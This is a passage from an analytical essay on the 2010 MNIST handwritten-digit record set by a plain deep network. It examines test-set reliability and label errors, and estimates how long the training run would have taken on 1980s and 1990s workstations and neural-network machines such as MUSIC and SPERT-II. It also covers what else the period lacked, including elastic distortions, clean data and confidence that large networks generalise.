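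The number of errors also depends on when training stops. If the group had used the test answers to choose the best stopping point, each of the seven deep networks would have made 3 to 13 fewer errors. The one trained on 18-pixel digits would have made 31 errors in total, as few as the whole committee. The group reported the higher figures as its results.

### Twenty years of testing on the same digits

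Overuse may also have made the official test digits less reliable, as Keysers feared. Even if nobody trains on them, people keep the ideas that score well and drop the others, so published error rates may gradually become too low.

Yadav and Bottou tested for this with the 50,000 test digits they had recovered. The table shows some of their results. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks from after 2010, and the last row is for a combination of three convolutional networks.

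| System | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 800 hidden neurons | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Combination of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every system had a higher error rate on the recovered digits, most of them by a quarter to a half. The comparison did not include the networks from Lugano. If they followed the same pattern, the 0.35% network would have an error rate of roughly 0.45% to 0.5% on fresh digits. Overuse of the test set may not be the only reason. The error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has very little to tune, also rose from 2.95% to 3.19%, so the official digits may be slightly easier.

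The ranking of the systems hardly changed. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to all of them being tested on the same digits, so that a comparison depends only on the digits where they disagree. In their example, two classifiers make 200 and 170 errors, of which 40 and 10 are not shared. The second classifier's lead would remain significant in a series of up to 4,545 comparisons, but the first classifier's own error rate would be uncertain by half a percentage point after only 50 experiments.

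VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are an exception. VGG-11 leads by 0.04 percentage points, or four errors, on the official digits, the same margin that set the 2010 record, but ResNet-18 is slightly ahead on the recovered digits.

### Mislabelled digits

Some of the MNIST test labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such mistakes in ten widely used test sets. For MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network and used a program to pick out the 100 test digits whose labels looked most doubtful given the network's predictions. They then showed each digit to five people recruited online and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it.

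For fifteen digits, or 0.15% of the test set, most reviewers did not support the official label. This was the lowest share in any of the ten sets. For ten of these digits, a majority preferred the program's suggestion. For three, a majority saw neither the official digit nor the suggested one, and for the other two there was no majority. More labels may be wrong, since nobody checked the 9,900 digits that the program did not flag. Five people can also misread a badly written digit.

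These 15 digits matter far more for a network with 35 errors than for one with 180. If the best network of 2010 classified the ten correctable digits as people do, ten of its 35 errors are due to wrong labels. Its lead over the 2006 record is smaller than the number of digits whose correct label is in dispute.

Human accuracy on the whole test set is also uncertain. Hinton guessed that people would make 20 to 30 errors, but said "nobody has had the patience to measure it". *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) still gives only an estimate of the human error rate, about 0.2%. By either estimate, the 2010 network was close to human accuracy, and further progress would depend more and more on digits that people can't read reliably.

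### Attempts to repeat the result

Three outside attempts with similar networks had error rates well above 0.35%, but none of them followed the full recipe. Hocke and Martinetz were looking for a way to avoid artificial training images. O'Shea left the distortions out. cybertronai's laptop experiment used distortions, but its elastic ones were much weaker, with an α of 8 instead of 36 to 38, and it updated the weights only after every 128 images.

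It also used far less computation than the page suggests. Training 536,000 weights on 60,000 images for 15 passes, at six operations per weight and image, takes 2.9 × 10¹² operations. The original took about 10¹⁶, some 3,500 times as many, whereas the page puts the ratio at about 50. An error rate of 1.17% after so little training neither confirms nor undermines the record.

The best support for the result therefore comes from the same group, whose six additional networks came close to it. Outsiders could check it today without much computing. A current graphics card can do 10¹⁶ operations in minutes if they come in large batches, and training image by image would be much slower but should still be practical. The unpublished settings, especially the exact distortions, would be a bigger obstacle. Perhaps nobody has tried because the answer would no longer change anything. In 2011, the group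 already called MNIST "an almost solved problem" in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, which also reports a convolutional network with 35 errors.

### The record today

The lowest published error rate on MNIST is now 0.09%, or nine errors, reported by An, Lee and colleagues (2020) in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*. They trained three types of convolutional network, which differ in filter size, on rotated and shifted digits. A majority vote among three networks made as few as 13 errors, and a second vote among three such groups reduced this to as few as nine. Both figures are their best results, so a typical run presumably does slightly worse.

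Hajnal still calls this the best published result. *Bayesian perspectives for quantum states and application to ab initio quantum chemistry* (2025) also gives 0.09% as the lowest reported error rate and 0.13% as the best entry on a widely used online list of results in 2023.

Nine errors are clearly fewer than 35, with a ratio of 3.9 on the stricter test, so the plain network's record has been beaten. The difference between nine and 13 could again be due to chance, and it is doubtful that nine is better than 13 at all. If the people in Northcutt and colleagues' study were right about the ten correctable labels, a system that read every digit correctly would score at least ten errors, and a system that scored nine would have to match at least one wrong label.

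## Could the network have been trained in the 1980s or 1990s?

The run that produced the 35-error network would have taken about ten years on a typical workstation of the late 1990s. On one from 1989, it would have taken at least a lifetime, and more likely centuries. But much faster computers existed. By the early 1990s, engineers in Zurich had built one that could probably have finished the run in eleven weeks, and LeCun's group used that machine to train a plain network on handwritten digits.

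### On a late-1990s workstation

Cireşan and colleagues give both of the ratios needed for a conversion. Their graphics card ran backpropagation 40 times faster than their processor from 2008. They also estimate that processor cores were "at least 20 times slower" when LeCun's group first tested plain networks on MNIST. Network 4, the best one, took 114.5 hours to train, so:

114.5 hours × 40 = 4,580 hours, or about six months, on the 2008 processor

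4,580 hours × 20 = 91,600 hours, or about ten and a half years, on a late-1990s processor

The early part of training took much less time. Networks of this size got below 1% error in less than two hours on the card, and the same conversion turns two hours into 67 days. Two months on one workstation would therefore have produced a plain network about as accurate as LeNet-5, which took two to three days to train. A run of that length was possible, but training to the record would have taken too long, at least on this kind of machine.

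Both ratios are rough. The card sped up image distortion only tenfold, not 40-fold, but correcting for this shortens the six months by just a week. The uncertainty in the factor of 20 matters more, because that figure is a round number and a lower limit.

LeNet-5's training time provides a check. According to LeCun and colleagues, a rival method needed 650,000 multiplications and additions per digit, about 60% more than LeNet-5, which therefore needed roughly 400,000. Twenty passes through 60,000 images come to 4.9 × 10¹¹ connection updates, where one update means taking one connection through the forward pass, the backward pass and the correction. Training took two to three days, which works out to 1.9 to 2.8 million updates per second. In a plain network every connection has its own weight, so connection updates and weight updates are the same, and network 4 needed 1.67 × 10¹⁵ of them.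 At LeNet-5's speed they would have taken 19 to 28 years.

Better programming would have helped. In *SPERT-II*, Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues optimised backpropagation by hand for two commercial workstations of the mid-1990s. They used online training, as Cireşan and colleagues did, on a plain network with 1.6 million weights. A mid-range SPARCstation 20 reached 4.18 million updates per second and a high-end IBM RS/6000-590 reached 17.2 million. At those speeds, network 4 would have taken 13 years on the SPARCstation and three on the IBM. Ten years is a fair middle estimate, but a skilled programmer with an expensive workstation could have finished much sooner.

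### On a workstation of 1989

In 1989 LeCun's group trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes, using a Sun-4/260 workstation. The network went through 7,291 training images 23 times, which makes 167,693 images in all. It has about 64,000 connections, and the run lasted three days, or 259,200 seconds. The workstation's effective speed was therefore

167,693 × 64,000 / 259,200 ≈ 41,000 connection updates per second

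At that speed, 1.67 × 10¹⁵ updates would have taken about 1,300 years. Even the first 30 passes, which were enough to get below 1% error, would have taken 17 years.

The speed is in line with that of other machines of the time. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, list 34,000 updates per second for a Sun 3 with a floating-point accelerator and 60,000 for a DEC 8600.

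The figure of 41,000 updates per second may still be several times too low for a plain network. A convolutional network requires extra bookkeeping to apply its filters across the image, whereas a plain one consists almost entirely of long, regular sums. LeCun and colleagues also wrote that a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed "several weeks" of training in 1989, but at 41,000 updates per second, LeNet-5's 20 passes through the training data would have taken 19 weeks.

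Asanović, in *Vector Microprocessors*, gives a much higher figure of about a million updates per second for the Sparcstation-1, a Sun workstation from 1989. This is hard to reconcile with a later test by another group, in which a newer Sparcstation 10 reached only 1.1 million. Even if Asanović's figure is right, the run would have taken 53 years, too long for anyone to wait.

### Supercomputers and neural network machines

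Researchers did not have to use workstations. Supercomputers could run backpropagation, and several groups built computers especially for training neural networks.

The table below converts published training speeds into the time needed for network 4's 1.67 × 10¹⁵ updates. The speeds for the Cray-2, the first Connection Machine and GF11 come from Witbrock and Zagha, and the one for SPERT-II from Wawrzynek and colleagues. The CM-2 speed comes from Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues' *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*. Most of the others come from Müller, Kocheisen and Gunzinger's *High Performance Neural Net Simulation on a Multiprocessor System with "Intelligent" Communication*. For the graphics card, the table uses the average speed over the whole run instead of the peak of 5 billion updates per second.

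| Machine | Million updates per second | Online training? | Time for network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260 workstation | 0.04 | Yes | 1,300 years |
| PC with a 486 processor | 0.47 | Yes | 113 years |
| Sparcstation 10 workstation | 1.1 | Yes | 48 years |
| Cray-2 | 7 | – | 8 years |
| Connection Machine, 64K processors | 13 | – | 4 years |
| Connection Machine CM-2, 64K processors | 40 | No | 16 months |
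| Cray C90, one processor | 65.6 | Yes | 10 months |
| SPERT-II, one board | 78.7 | Yes | 8 months |
| Ring Array Processor, 40 processors | 106 | Yes | 6 months |
| NEC SX-3, one processor | 130 | Yes | 5 months |
| MUSIC, 60 processors | 247 | Yes | 11 weeks |
| GF11, 356 processors | 901 | No | 3 weeks |
| GTX 280 graphics card (2008) | 4,100 | Yes | 5 days |

The speeds of GF11 and the CM-2 are less useful than they look. Each processor in GF11, an experimental IBM computer, held a complete copy of the network and trained it on different examples. The processors then added up their corrections and applied the total, so each weight change used at least 356 examples, instead of one as in online training. Witbrock and Zagha reached their top speed by applying the corrections only once per pass through the training examples. They estimated that applying them after every 512 examples, with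 512 processors, would cut the speed to about 180 million updates per second.

Making fewer, larger corrections can mean that training needs many more passes through the data. Witbrock and Zagha's test problem, NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text, takes ten passes with online training, and they thought it unlikely that ten pooled corrections, one per pass, could do as well. But they did not think online training was always better. In speech experiments with recurrent networks, it tended to get stuck at a level of error where training with pooled corrections did not. Frequent corrections do seem to help plain networks on MNIST, as Yadav and Bottou found.

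The CM-2 had the same limitation. Its speed is also an extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues measured 2.5 million updates per second on a machine with 4,096 processors and scaled the figure up to the full 65,536. The full machine would have pooled the corrections from 1,024 copies of the network.

### Would the network have fitted?

Network 4's 48 megabytes of weights were too much for some of the machines. Each GF11 processor had about half a million words of main memory, and the program kept three numbers for every weight, so a network could have at most about 170,000 weights. Network 4 has 70 times as many. The whole machine had over a gigabyte of memory, but using it for one large network would have required a different program, with far more communication between the processors.

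CNAPS, a commercial chip for neural networks, had a similar problem. Wawrzynek and colleagues note that one chip could store 128K two-byte weights and had only a narrow connection to external memory. Storing Network 4's weights would have taken 93 chips.

A network the size of the 2010 record-holder would have fitted into the memory of the Connection Machine, a computer of the late 1980s, but training it would have taken about four years. *Network learning on the connection machine*, which describes an early backpropagation program for the machine, puts the largest possible network at 16 million connections. The program ran at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2, and communication between processors limited its speed.

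The Ring Array Processor would have been much faster. Researchers in Berkeley built it for speech recognition by connecting up to 40 signal-processing chips in a ring, and Asanović dates it to 1989. If the weights fitted, at 1.2 megabytes per chip, it could have finished the training run in six months. It is the only machine in the table that makes the record look even barely possible by the end of the 1980s.

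### The machine in Zurich

MUSIC, built at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, also had its 60 processors in a ring, but all of them worked on the same image and the same layer. Each processor computed the outputs of some of the neurons and passed them round the ring to the others. This allowed online training. To avoid sending weights round the ring as well, MUSIC stored each weight twice, once where the forward pass needed it and once where the backward pass did. Two copies of network 4's weights take up 97 megabytes, and MUSIC had 180 megabytes of memory.

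The conversion to eleven weeks assumes that network 4 would have run as fast as the networks Müller and colleagues tested. That seems safe, because larger networks made better use of the processors in their tests, and network 4 was much larger than theirs.

MUSIC would also have needed a steady supply of distorted images. Distorting a full set took 93 seconds on the 2008 processor and would have taken 31 minutes on a late-1990s one. MUSIC would have needed 49 minutes to train on the set, so a late-1990s workstation could have kept up. A workstation from the early 1990s probably could not have, so MUSIC might have had to distort some of the images itself.

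Thirty passes of network 4 would have taken MUSIC about a day. MUSIC could have trained network 1, the smallest of the five from 2010, in nine days, even if that network needed all 2,300 passes to reach 49 errors. The best of LeCun and colleagues' systems in 1998 made 70 errors.

By 1995, LeCun's group had used MUSIC to train its plain network for deslanted digits, a job equivalent to seven days on a Sparc 10. Müller and colleagues estimated that MUSIC was 60 times as fast as that workstation with a program written in C, and 240 times as fast with one written in assembler, a language closer to the hardware. At those speeds, the job would have taken between 42 minutes and about three hours. Nine days to train network 1 would have been a plausible request, though eleven weeks for network 4 would have been a large one.

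Limited computing power was therefore only one obstacle. The plain networks of the 1990s gave researchers little reason to expect that a bigger one would justify even nine days on a supercomputer, and nobody yet had the elastic distortions used to train the 2010 networks.

### The boards in Berkeley

Researchers in Berkeley did believe in large plain networks and used them for speech recognition, where a network takes in a fraction of a second of sound and estimates which speech sound it belongs to. Asanović describes the group's research as "compute-limited" by training these networks. According to UC Berkeley's *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997), the researchers set out in the early 1990s to learn whether networks with several million weights would be useful. They could not answer the question with any hardware on sale, so they designed their own processor.

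The result was SPERT-II, a board that plugged into a Sun workstation. It saved space and time by storing weights as 16-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. One board trained a large speech network about 19 times faster than a SPARCstation 20. Each board had only 8 megabytes of memory, enough for about 4 million weights, but several boards could work together.

UC Berkeley credits TetraSPERT, a system with four of these boards, with over a billion connection updates per second. This number is too high to be a training speed. If it were one, TetraSPERT would be within a factor of about four of the 2008 graphics card. Each board's processor could do eight multiplications with additions per clock cycle, at 40 million cycles per second, so four boards could do up to 1.28 billion per second, and training takes two or three for every weight. The number probably refers to the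 forward pass alone, for which Wawrzynek and colleagues measured 276 million connections per second on one board.

At four times the training speed of one board, four boards would have made 315 million updates per second, and a five-board prototype reached just over 530 million. At those speeds, training network 4 would have taken five to nine weeks. Its weights would also have fitted into the four boards' 32 megabytes, as long as each weight was stored only once.

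However, the 16-bit weights might have spoiled the run. If the 16 bits cover the range from −2 to 2, neighbouring values are 0.00006 apart, and the board has to round every new weight to one of them. Cireşan and colleagues reduced the learning rate to 0.000001, so towards the end a typical correction would have been far smaller than this gap and would have been lost in the rounding. Wawrzynek and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with 16-bit weights trained about as well as those with ordinary decimals, but training with such small final steps is an unusually hard case. Using 32-bit weights would have required at least six boards and slower arithmetic.

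The Berkeley group did complete one run on a comparable scale. Ellis (1998), in *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort*, reports training networks with a single hidden layer to recognise speech in news broadcasts:

| Hidden neurons | Hours of speech | Training time | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% |

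The training labels also improved, so size and data may not explain all of the gains. The largest network had about 2.5 million weights and, according to a second presentation by Ellis (1998), a training set of 32 million examples. If it ran on four boards at 315 million updates per second, it could have received 5.7 × 10¹⁴ updates in 21 days, a third of what network 4 received.

In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) found that performance kept improving as they enlarged the network and the training set together, although the gains shrank for the largest systems. They wrote that they were still surprised that such a simple system worked so well. Eleven years before the 2010 MNIST record, a group with fast enough hardware had thus observed that plain networks improve with size, data and training time. This is good evidence for the modest version of the compute-bottleneck thesis, and it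 comes from a harder problem than recognizing digits.

### Who could use these machines?

Most researchers could not have trained the network on the supercomputers of the time, because a Cray or a full Connection Machine cost millions of dollars and many users shared it. A single run like network 4's would have occupied one processor of a Cray C90 for ten months. The GTX 280 did the work of 62 such processors, cost a few hundred dollars, and was in a computer that nobody else needed to use.

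The experimental machines were even scarcer. Witbrock and Zagha worked at Carnegie Mellon University, where a typical training run for their speech project took about a week on a Convex C-1. They could use GF11 only because IBM offered them the chance. Just 356 of its 566 processors worked properly, its disks did not work at all, and hardware errors were so frequent during development that the program replaced absurdly large corrections with zero. With 512 processors switched on, they could measure the machine's speed, but its results were wrong. These faults would have made GF11 a poor choice for a run lasting weeks.

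Berkeley made its hardware more widely available than most. It built over 50 SPERT systems and sent some to other groups, and in the project's later years every speech researcher there had their own board. About 52 of these boards would match the training speed of one GTX 280, a graphics card that a student could buy in 2008, so all the boards the project built over five years were together roughly as fast as one such card.

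MUSIC was also hard to program. According to Müller and colleagues, getting its full speed took eight times as much programming effort as writing the same algorithm for a workstation. Writing the program in C took only twice as much effort as on a workstation, but it then ran at a quarter of the speed, so training network 4 would have taken ten months instead of eleven weeks.

### One run is not enough

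These conversions are for a single run with settings already known to be good. But Cireşan and colleagues first tested distortions on small networks, then trained five large ones. The five took 356.5 hours in total on the graphics card, or about 15 days. The same work would have taken 33 years on one late-1990s workstation, or seven months on MUSIC with no other users.

A laboratory with five workstations could have trained the five networks side by side, but it would still have waited ten years for network 4. Each correction depends on the one before, and ordinary computers linked together exchanged results too slowly to share the work. Such waits hamper trial and error most, because a researcher can test very few distortion settings if a bad one shows up only after several months.

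The speech researchers in Berkeley worked differently. Ellis describes "scores of trainings" over six months, most of them presumably on small networks, and the three-week run was the largest of a series. Asanović says they routinely ran jobs of one "GFLOP-day", a day's work at a billion operations per second. Network 4's 10¹⁶ operations amount to about 116 GFLOP-days.

Computers were also improving so quickly that researchers had a good reason not to start a very long run. If processors became 20 times faster in ten years, they gained about 35% a year. At that rate, someone who faced a ten-and-a-half-year run in 1998 could have waited four years, bought a computer more than three times as fast, and finished about three years earlier than by starting at once. LeCun and colleagues describe the same attitude toward a much shorter run. A network like LeNet-5 was "not even considered" in 1989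 because it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had.

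## Apart from computing power, what did the 1980s lack?

Most of the techniques behind the 2010 record were in use by 1989, but researchers still lacked elastic distortions and a large, clean, public set of digits to train on. Probably just as important, the leading experts in reading digits with neural networks had theoretical reasons to think that a big plain network would fail, and a faster computer alone would not have changed their minds.

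### When each ingredient appeared

| Ingredient | Date | Situation in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates after every image | 1960s | Known |
| Backpropagation | 1970 to 1986 | Known |
| Small random starting weights | By 1986 | Known, but with no reliable rule for their size |
| Falling learning rate | By 1989 | Known |
| Stretched tanh | Probably 1989 | Known |
| Affine distortions | 1990s | Easy to invent, since simple shifts were in use |
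| 60,000 clean, public training digits | 1994 | Missing, though one group had 35,200 rougher ones |
| Elastic distortions, new for every pass | 2003 | Easy to invent, but of little use without many passes |
| Programmable graphics cards | 2007 | Out of reach |
| 2,300 passes with 12 million weights | 2010 | Out of reach on almost any machine |

Cireşan and colleagues treated the training method as common knowledge, citing five pages of a general AI textbook for online backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa had described an efficient way to compute the derivatives it needs in a 1970 master's thesis, and Paul Werbos wrote about training neural networks with them in a 1974 dissertation. The theory of online updates goes back to the 1960s, but LeCun and colleagues say it had no practical success on difficult problems until the mid-1980s. In *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* (1989), Martin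 and Pittman were already lowering the learning rate when training accuracy began to oscillate or levelled off.

Of the old ingredients, only the size of the starting weights could have spoiled the run. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, drew the weights at random from a range that depends on F, the number of inputs to the neuron. In copies of the paper the range looks like ±2.4/F, but a square root may have dropped out, which would make it ±2.4/√F. For a deep plain network with layers of 1,000 neurons and the stretched tanh, the linear approximation used earlier for vanishing gradients predicts that ±2.4/F would multiply the error signal by 0.05 at each layer. Over the four steps from the fifth hidden layer back to the first, the signal would shrink to about six millionths of its size. With the square root, it would grow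 by a factor of 1.6 per layer, which is probably tolerable over so few layers. Someone who used the range without the square root could easily have concluded that deep plain networks do not train.

### Distorted images before 2003

Researchers were already making artificial training images in the 1980s. In a small 1989 experiment, LeCun started with 120 digits drawn with a mouse and made 480 images by placing each one in four neighbouring positions. A year earlier, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University had used 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads to train a network called ALVINN to steer a van. Real pictures would have been difficult to collect, and a change in the camera's angle would have meant collecting them all again. At ALVINN's low resolution, the artificial roads were hard to tell from real ones. Real examples soon became easier to get. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting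 Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version that learned in under five minutes by watching a human drive.

*Understanding data augmentation for classification* (2016) traces data augmentation for characters to a model of the defects that printing and handwriting introduce. A later system randomly warped recorded pen strokes. By 1998 LeCun's group was making hundreds of thousands of shifted, scaled, squeezed and slanted copies of MNIST digits.

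Elastic distortion would have been a modest step from there. A competent image-processing programmer of 1989 could have written the three parts it needs, which are random numbers, Gaussian smoothing and interpolation. It would also have been fast enough for the small data sets of the time. By the conversions used earlier for training, a 1989 workstation would have needed about an hour to distort 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, while one training pass over the same images would have taken about three hours. A better program could have cut that hour considerably. Cireşan and colleagues averaged over a square of 441 cells for every displacement, but smoothing along the rows and then along the columns gives the same Gaussian result with only 42 multiplications.

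Slow computers did not prevent anyone from inventing elastic distortion in 1989, but an inventor might not have noticed how well it worked, because the benefit of training on distorted images builds up over many passes. LeCun's group still stopped at 20 passes in 1998, and with so few, distorted digits helped LeNet-5 only slightly. Slow computers therefore made elastic distortion much less rewarding to look for.

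### How many digits were there?

The 1989 experiments used 9,298 digits from handwritten postcodes on mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. LeCun's group used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. For a second network that year, they added 2,549 printed digits to the training set, but it was still only a sixth the size of MNIST's.

In 1998 LeCun and colleagues wrote that they had not considered a network like LeNet-5 in 1989 partly because they had too little data and partly because training was too slow. In the same paper they listed three separate developments that had changed character recognition over the previous decade: cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases for problems with a large market, and learning methods that could use both.

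But Martin and Pittman, at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, had far more digits. They had 40,000, scanned from the amounts on bank cheques, and trained on up to 35,200, more than half as many as MNIST contains. Labelling cannot have been most of the work, since one person typing a digit per second could label 60,000 in 17 hours. Obtaining real documents, scanning them and cutting the numbers into single digits presumably took much more effort.

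The programs of the time also did this work badly. One person who read cheque digits from the cut-out images got 3.4% wrong, far more than clerks reading the whole cheque, because the program had often cut in the wrong place. Two people who tried the postcode test set averaged 2.5% errors. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues blamed about half of their network's errors on faulty cutting and another quarter on wrong labels.

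An error rate of 0.35% was therefore hardly possible on the data of 1989 with any network or computer. Martin and Pittman's best networks had an error rate of about 4% on the cheque digits. The 2010 network, trained on the same digits, might have reached 3.5%, and a gain of half a percentage point would probably not have led anyone to revise the theory of neural networks. Among other things, MNIST supplied test data clean enough for a large improvement in a network to show up in its error rate.

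### Too many weights

LeCun's group also objected to plain networks because they expected them to overfit. A fully connected network powerful enough for the task, they wrote, "would have far too many parameters to be able to generalize correctly". They tried to use as few adjustable weights as possible without losing too much power. Their second postcode network had only 2,578, after they cut an earlier design to a quarter of its size. The plain network that made 35 errors in 2010 had about 4,700 times as many.

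They had some evidence from LeCun's experiment with mouse-drawn digits, which compared five small networks that all learned their 320 training images perfectly. A plain network with 12 hidden neurons and 3,214 weights got 87% of the test images right, while a convolutional network with 1,060 weights got 98.4%. But the test strongly favoured the convolutional network, because such networks are designed to recognise shifted copies of an image. LeCun divided the 480 images into training and test sets at random after making the shifted copies, so nearly every test image was a shifted copy of some training image.

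Theory pointed the same way. Baum and Haussler (1989) asked how many examples a network needs before good performance on them can be trusted to carry over to new ones. For a network with W weights and N neurons that should make a share ε of errors on new examples, a number of the order of

(W / ε) × log(N / ε)

is enough, provided the network gets no more than half that share of its training examples wrong. With fewer than about W/ε examples, there are some tasks on which it will fail. Baum and Haussler suggested W/ε as a rule of thumb, which means ten examples per weight for an error rate of 10%.

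For the 2010 network, the rule of thumb gives 12.1 million / 0.0035, or about 3.5 billion examples. Cireşan and colleagues had 60,000 digits. Even if each of their 138 million distorted copies counts as a new example, which is generous, they had only about 1/25 of the number required. A theorist in 1989 would have had good reason to advise against the plan.

The rule was already failing, though. It implied that the second postcode network needed 76,000 examples to reach its 3.4% test error, but LeCun's group had 9,840. In the next paper in the same conference volume, Martin and Pittman challenged the rule more directly. They trained plain networks with one hidden layer of 50, 170 or 383 neurons, the largest of which had 142,103 weights. The smaller networks did no better, whatever the size of the training set. By the rule, the largest network needed over a million examples to reach 10% error,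 but about 5,000 were enough. They pointed out that Baum and Haussler's result covers the worst task a network could face, and that reading digits is probably far from the worst.

They also tried local connections and shared weights, the main ingredients of a convolutional network. These helped slightly, mostly when there were few training examples. They advised anyone building a character reader to use limited resources to collect more data instead of trying out network designs. Cireşan and colleagues did much the same in 2010, using a program to generate the data.

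Martin and Pittman's result is weakened by two features of their experiment. They usually stopped training at 2% to 3% error on the training set, which guards against overfitting. Their networks also made 4% errors where a person made 3.4%, so a better design could show almost no advantage. On the cleaner MNIST digits of 1998, convolutional networks made far fewer errors than plain ones. Martin and Pittman were right that extra weights did little harm, but their data could not show whether convolution helped much.

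The belief that big networks generalise badly persisted after the 1980s. In 2000, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles still called it the conventional wisdom in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*. They tested it on seven problems, including pronouncing English text and steering a vehicle, using plain networks with 2 to 800 hidden neurons and deliberately small training sets of 100 to 1,000 examples. The networks that were too big did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm. Using a slightly too small network usually hurt performance more than using one that was too big.

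LeCun's group had run into the same thing. Their plain network of 1998 with 1,000 hidden neurons had about 795,000 weights, or 13 for every training image, and yet it got more than 95% of the test digits right. They called this "somewhat of a mystery". In the usual account, which they also gave, the gap between test error and training error is roughly

k × (h / P)^α

where P is the number of training examples, h is the network's effective capacity, α is between 0.5 and 1, and k is a constant. The argument against plain networks works only if h grows with the number of weights. LeCun and colleagues guessed that it does not, at least early in training. While the weights are small, every neuron works in the nearly straight middle part of its squashing curve, so the whole network can do little more than a single layer could. Its capacity grows only as the weights do.

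Caruana and colleagues found evidence for something like this. They followed a network with 800 hidden neurons as it learned to pronounce English and compared its answers with those of the best smaller networks. Its answers first resembled those of the network with 10 hidden neurons, then 25, then 50. Stopping training at the right moment therefore gives something like a small network from a big one. In other experiments, conjugate gradient, a more sophisticated training method, overfitted much more than ordinary backpropagation.

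The mistaken belief was itself partly a result of slow computers. Caruana and colleagues say that users noticed the lack of overfitting once it became feasible to train large networks on real problems. But Martin and Pittman had already noticed it in 1989, with the computers of the time, and few people seem to have seen what it implied. By the late 1990s, someone could have tested the belief on MNIST with a two-month run on one workstation, so it is hard to blame the hardware for nobody trying.

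### The 1989 network with later ideas

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the first postcode network of 1989 and asked how much three decades of later ideas would have improved it. He kept the network about the same size and changed the methods, whereas Cireşan and colleagues had run an old method on new hardware.

The network is convolutional and has 9,760 weights. Karpathy believed that the postcode digits were lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and randomly selected as many as the original work had used, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. His training run took about 90 seconds on a fanless laptop, compared with three days for the original.

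The 1989 network had made 102 test errors, and the rebuilt one made 82. Karpathy then added these changes one after another:

| Change, on top of the previous ones | Passes | Test errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy instead of squared error | 23 | 87 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a modern version of gradient descent | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of up to one pixel | 60 | 43 | 2.19% |
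| Dropout, and rectifiers instead of tanh | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the others don't depend on them too much. Here it switched off a quarter of the neurons feeding the network's largest layer. Replacing tanh with rectifiers made little difference by itself, so Karpathy credits dropout with most of the last improvement.

He also used the original method to train the network on 50,000 digits, about seven times the original 7,291. After 100 passes it made 54 errors. When he combined the extra digits with all the later techniques, it made 24. Extra passes over the original digits, with no other change, did not substantially improve the results.

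That last result is the most useful for the question of computing power, because this network had already learned nearly all its training digits. A faster machine would just have let it go over them again. It needed new images or a way of making them. Shifting the images removed 29 errors, more than half of the total improvement, and is the only step in the table too large to attribute to chance under the stricter test used earlier for the MNIST records. It is also the technique LeCun most obviously could have used, since he had shifted his mouse-drawn digits in the same year.

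The better methods needed 80 passes instead of 23, which would have lengthened the original run from three days to between ten and twelve. That was long but feasible, so for this network the missing ideas mattered more than any faster computer would have without them.

Karpathy is right that the larger data set does not slow down the finished network, but training on it would have taken three months on the 1989 workstation. One hundred passes through 50,000 digits come to 5 million training images, compared with 168,000 in the original run.

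The exact error counts do not apply to the real postcodes. Those digits were often badly cut or wrongly labelled, and two people made errors on 2.5% of them, about 50 of the 2,007. A network with 32 errors would have beaten them, so the MNIST digits must be easier. Karpathy also had to guess at parts of the method. The 1989 paper explicitly leaves out how two of the layers are connected, and he replaced its special training algorithm with ordinary gradient descent. A programmer who publishes as raphaelsenn found similar gaps in another reimplementation, including the learning rate, and could not find the original digits either. Karpathy mentions no separate validation set, so he probably judged each change by the test errors, which would make the final figures slightly too good.

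More importantly for the 2010 record, this was a small network with knowledge of images built in. Nobody seems to have done the same for a plain network with 7,291 digits and elastic distortions. That would be the closest test of what a researcher in 1989 could have achieved with the right ideas, and it would take very little time on a current machine.

Karpathy also knew in advance which ideas would work. The five runs in the table would have taken about four weeks on the 1989 workstation. That excludes his unsuccessful experiments, such as a small transformer (a newer kind of network), which could not match the convolutional network. Someone without his hindsight would have needed many more runs. He concluded that even with hindsight, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer in 1989 to make further progress.

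## Do plain networks hold up against convolutional ones and on harder images?

On digits, plain networks were as accurate as convolutional ones, but they needed about 160 times as many weights and 18 times as much arithmetic. On photographs, they do much worse unless they first train on millions of additional labelled pictures. The group in Lugano was also training convolutional networks within a year of the plain network's record, before that comparison on photographs was made. By 2012 it was using them for tasks ranging from digits to traffic signs.

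### The convolutional networks of 2011 and 2012

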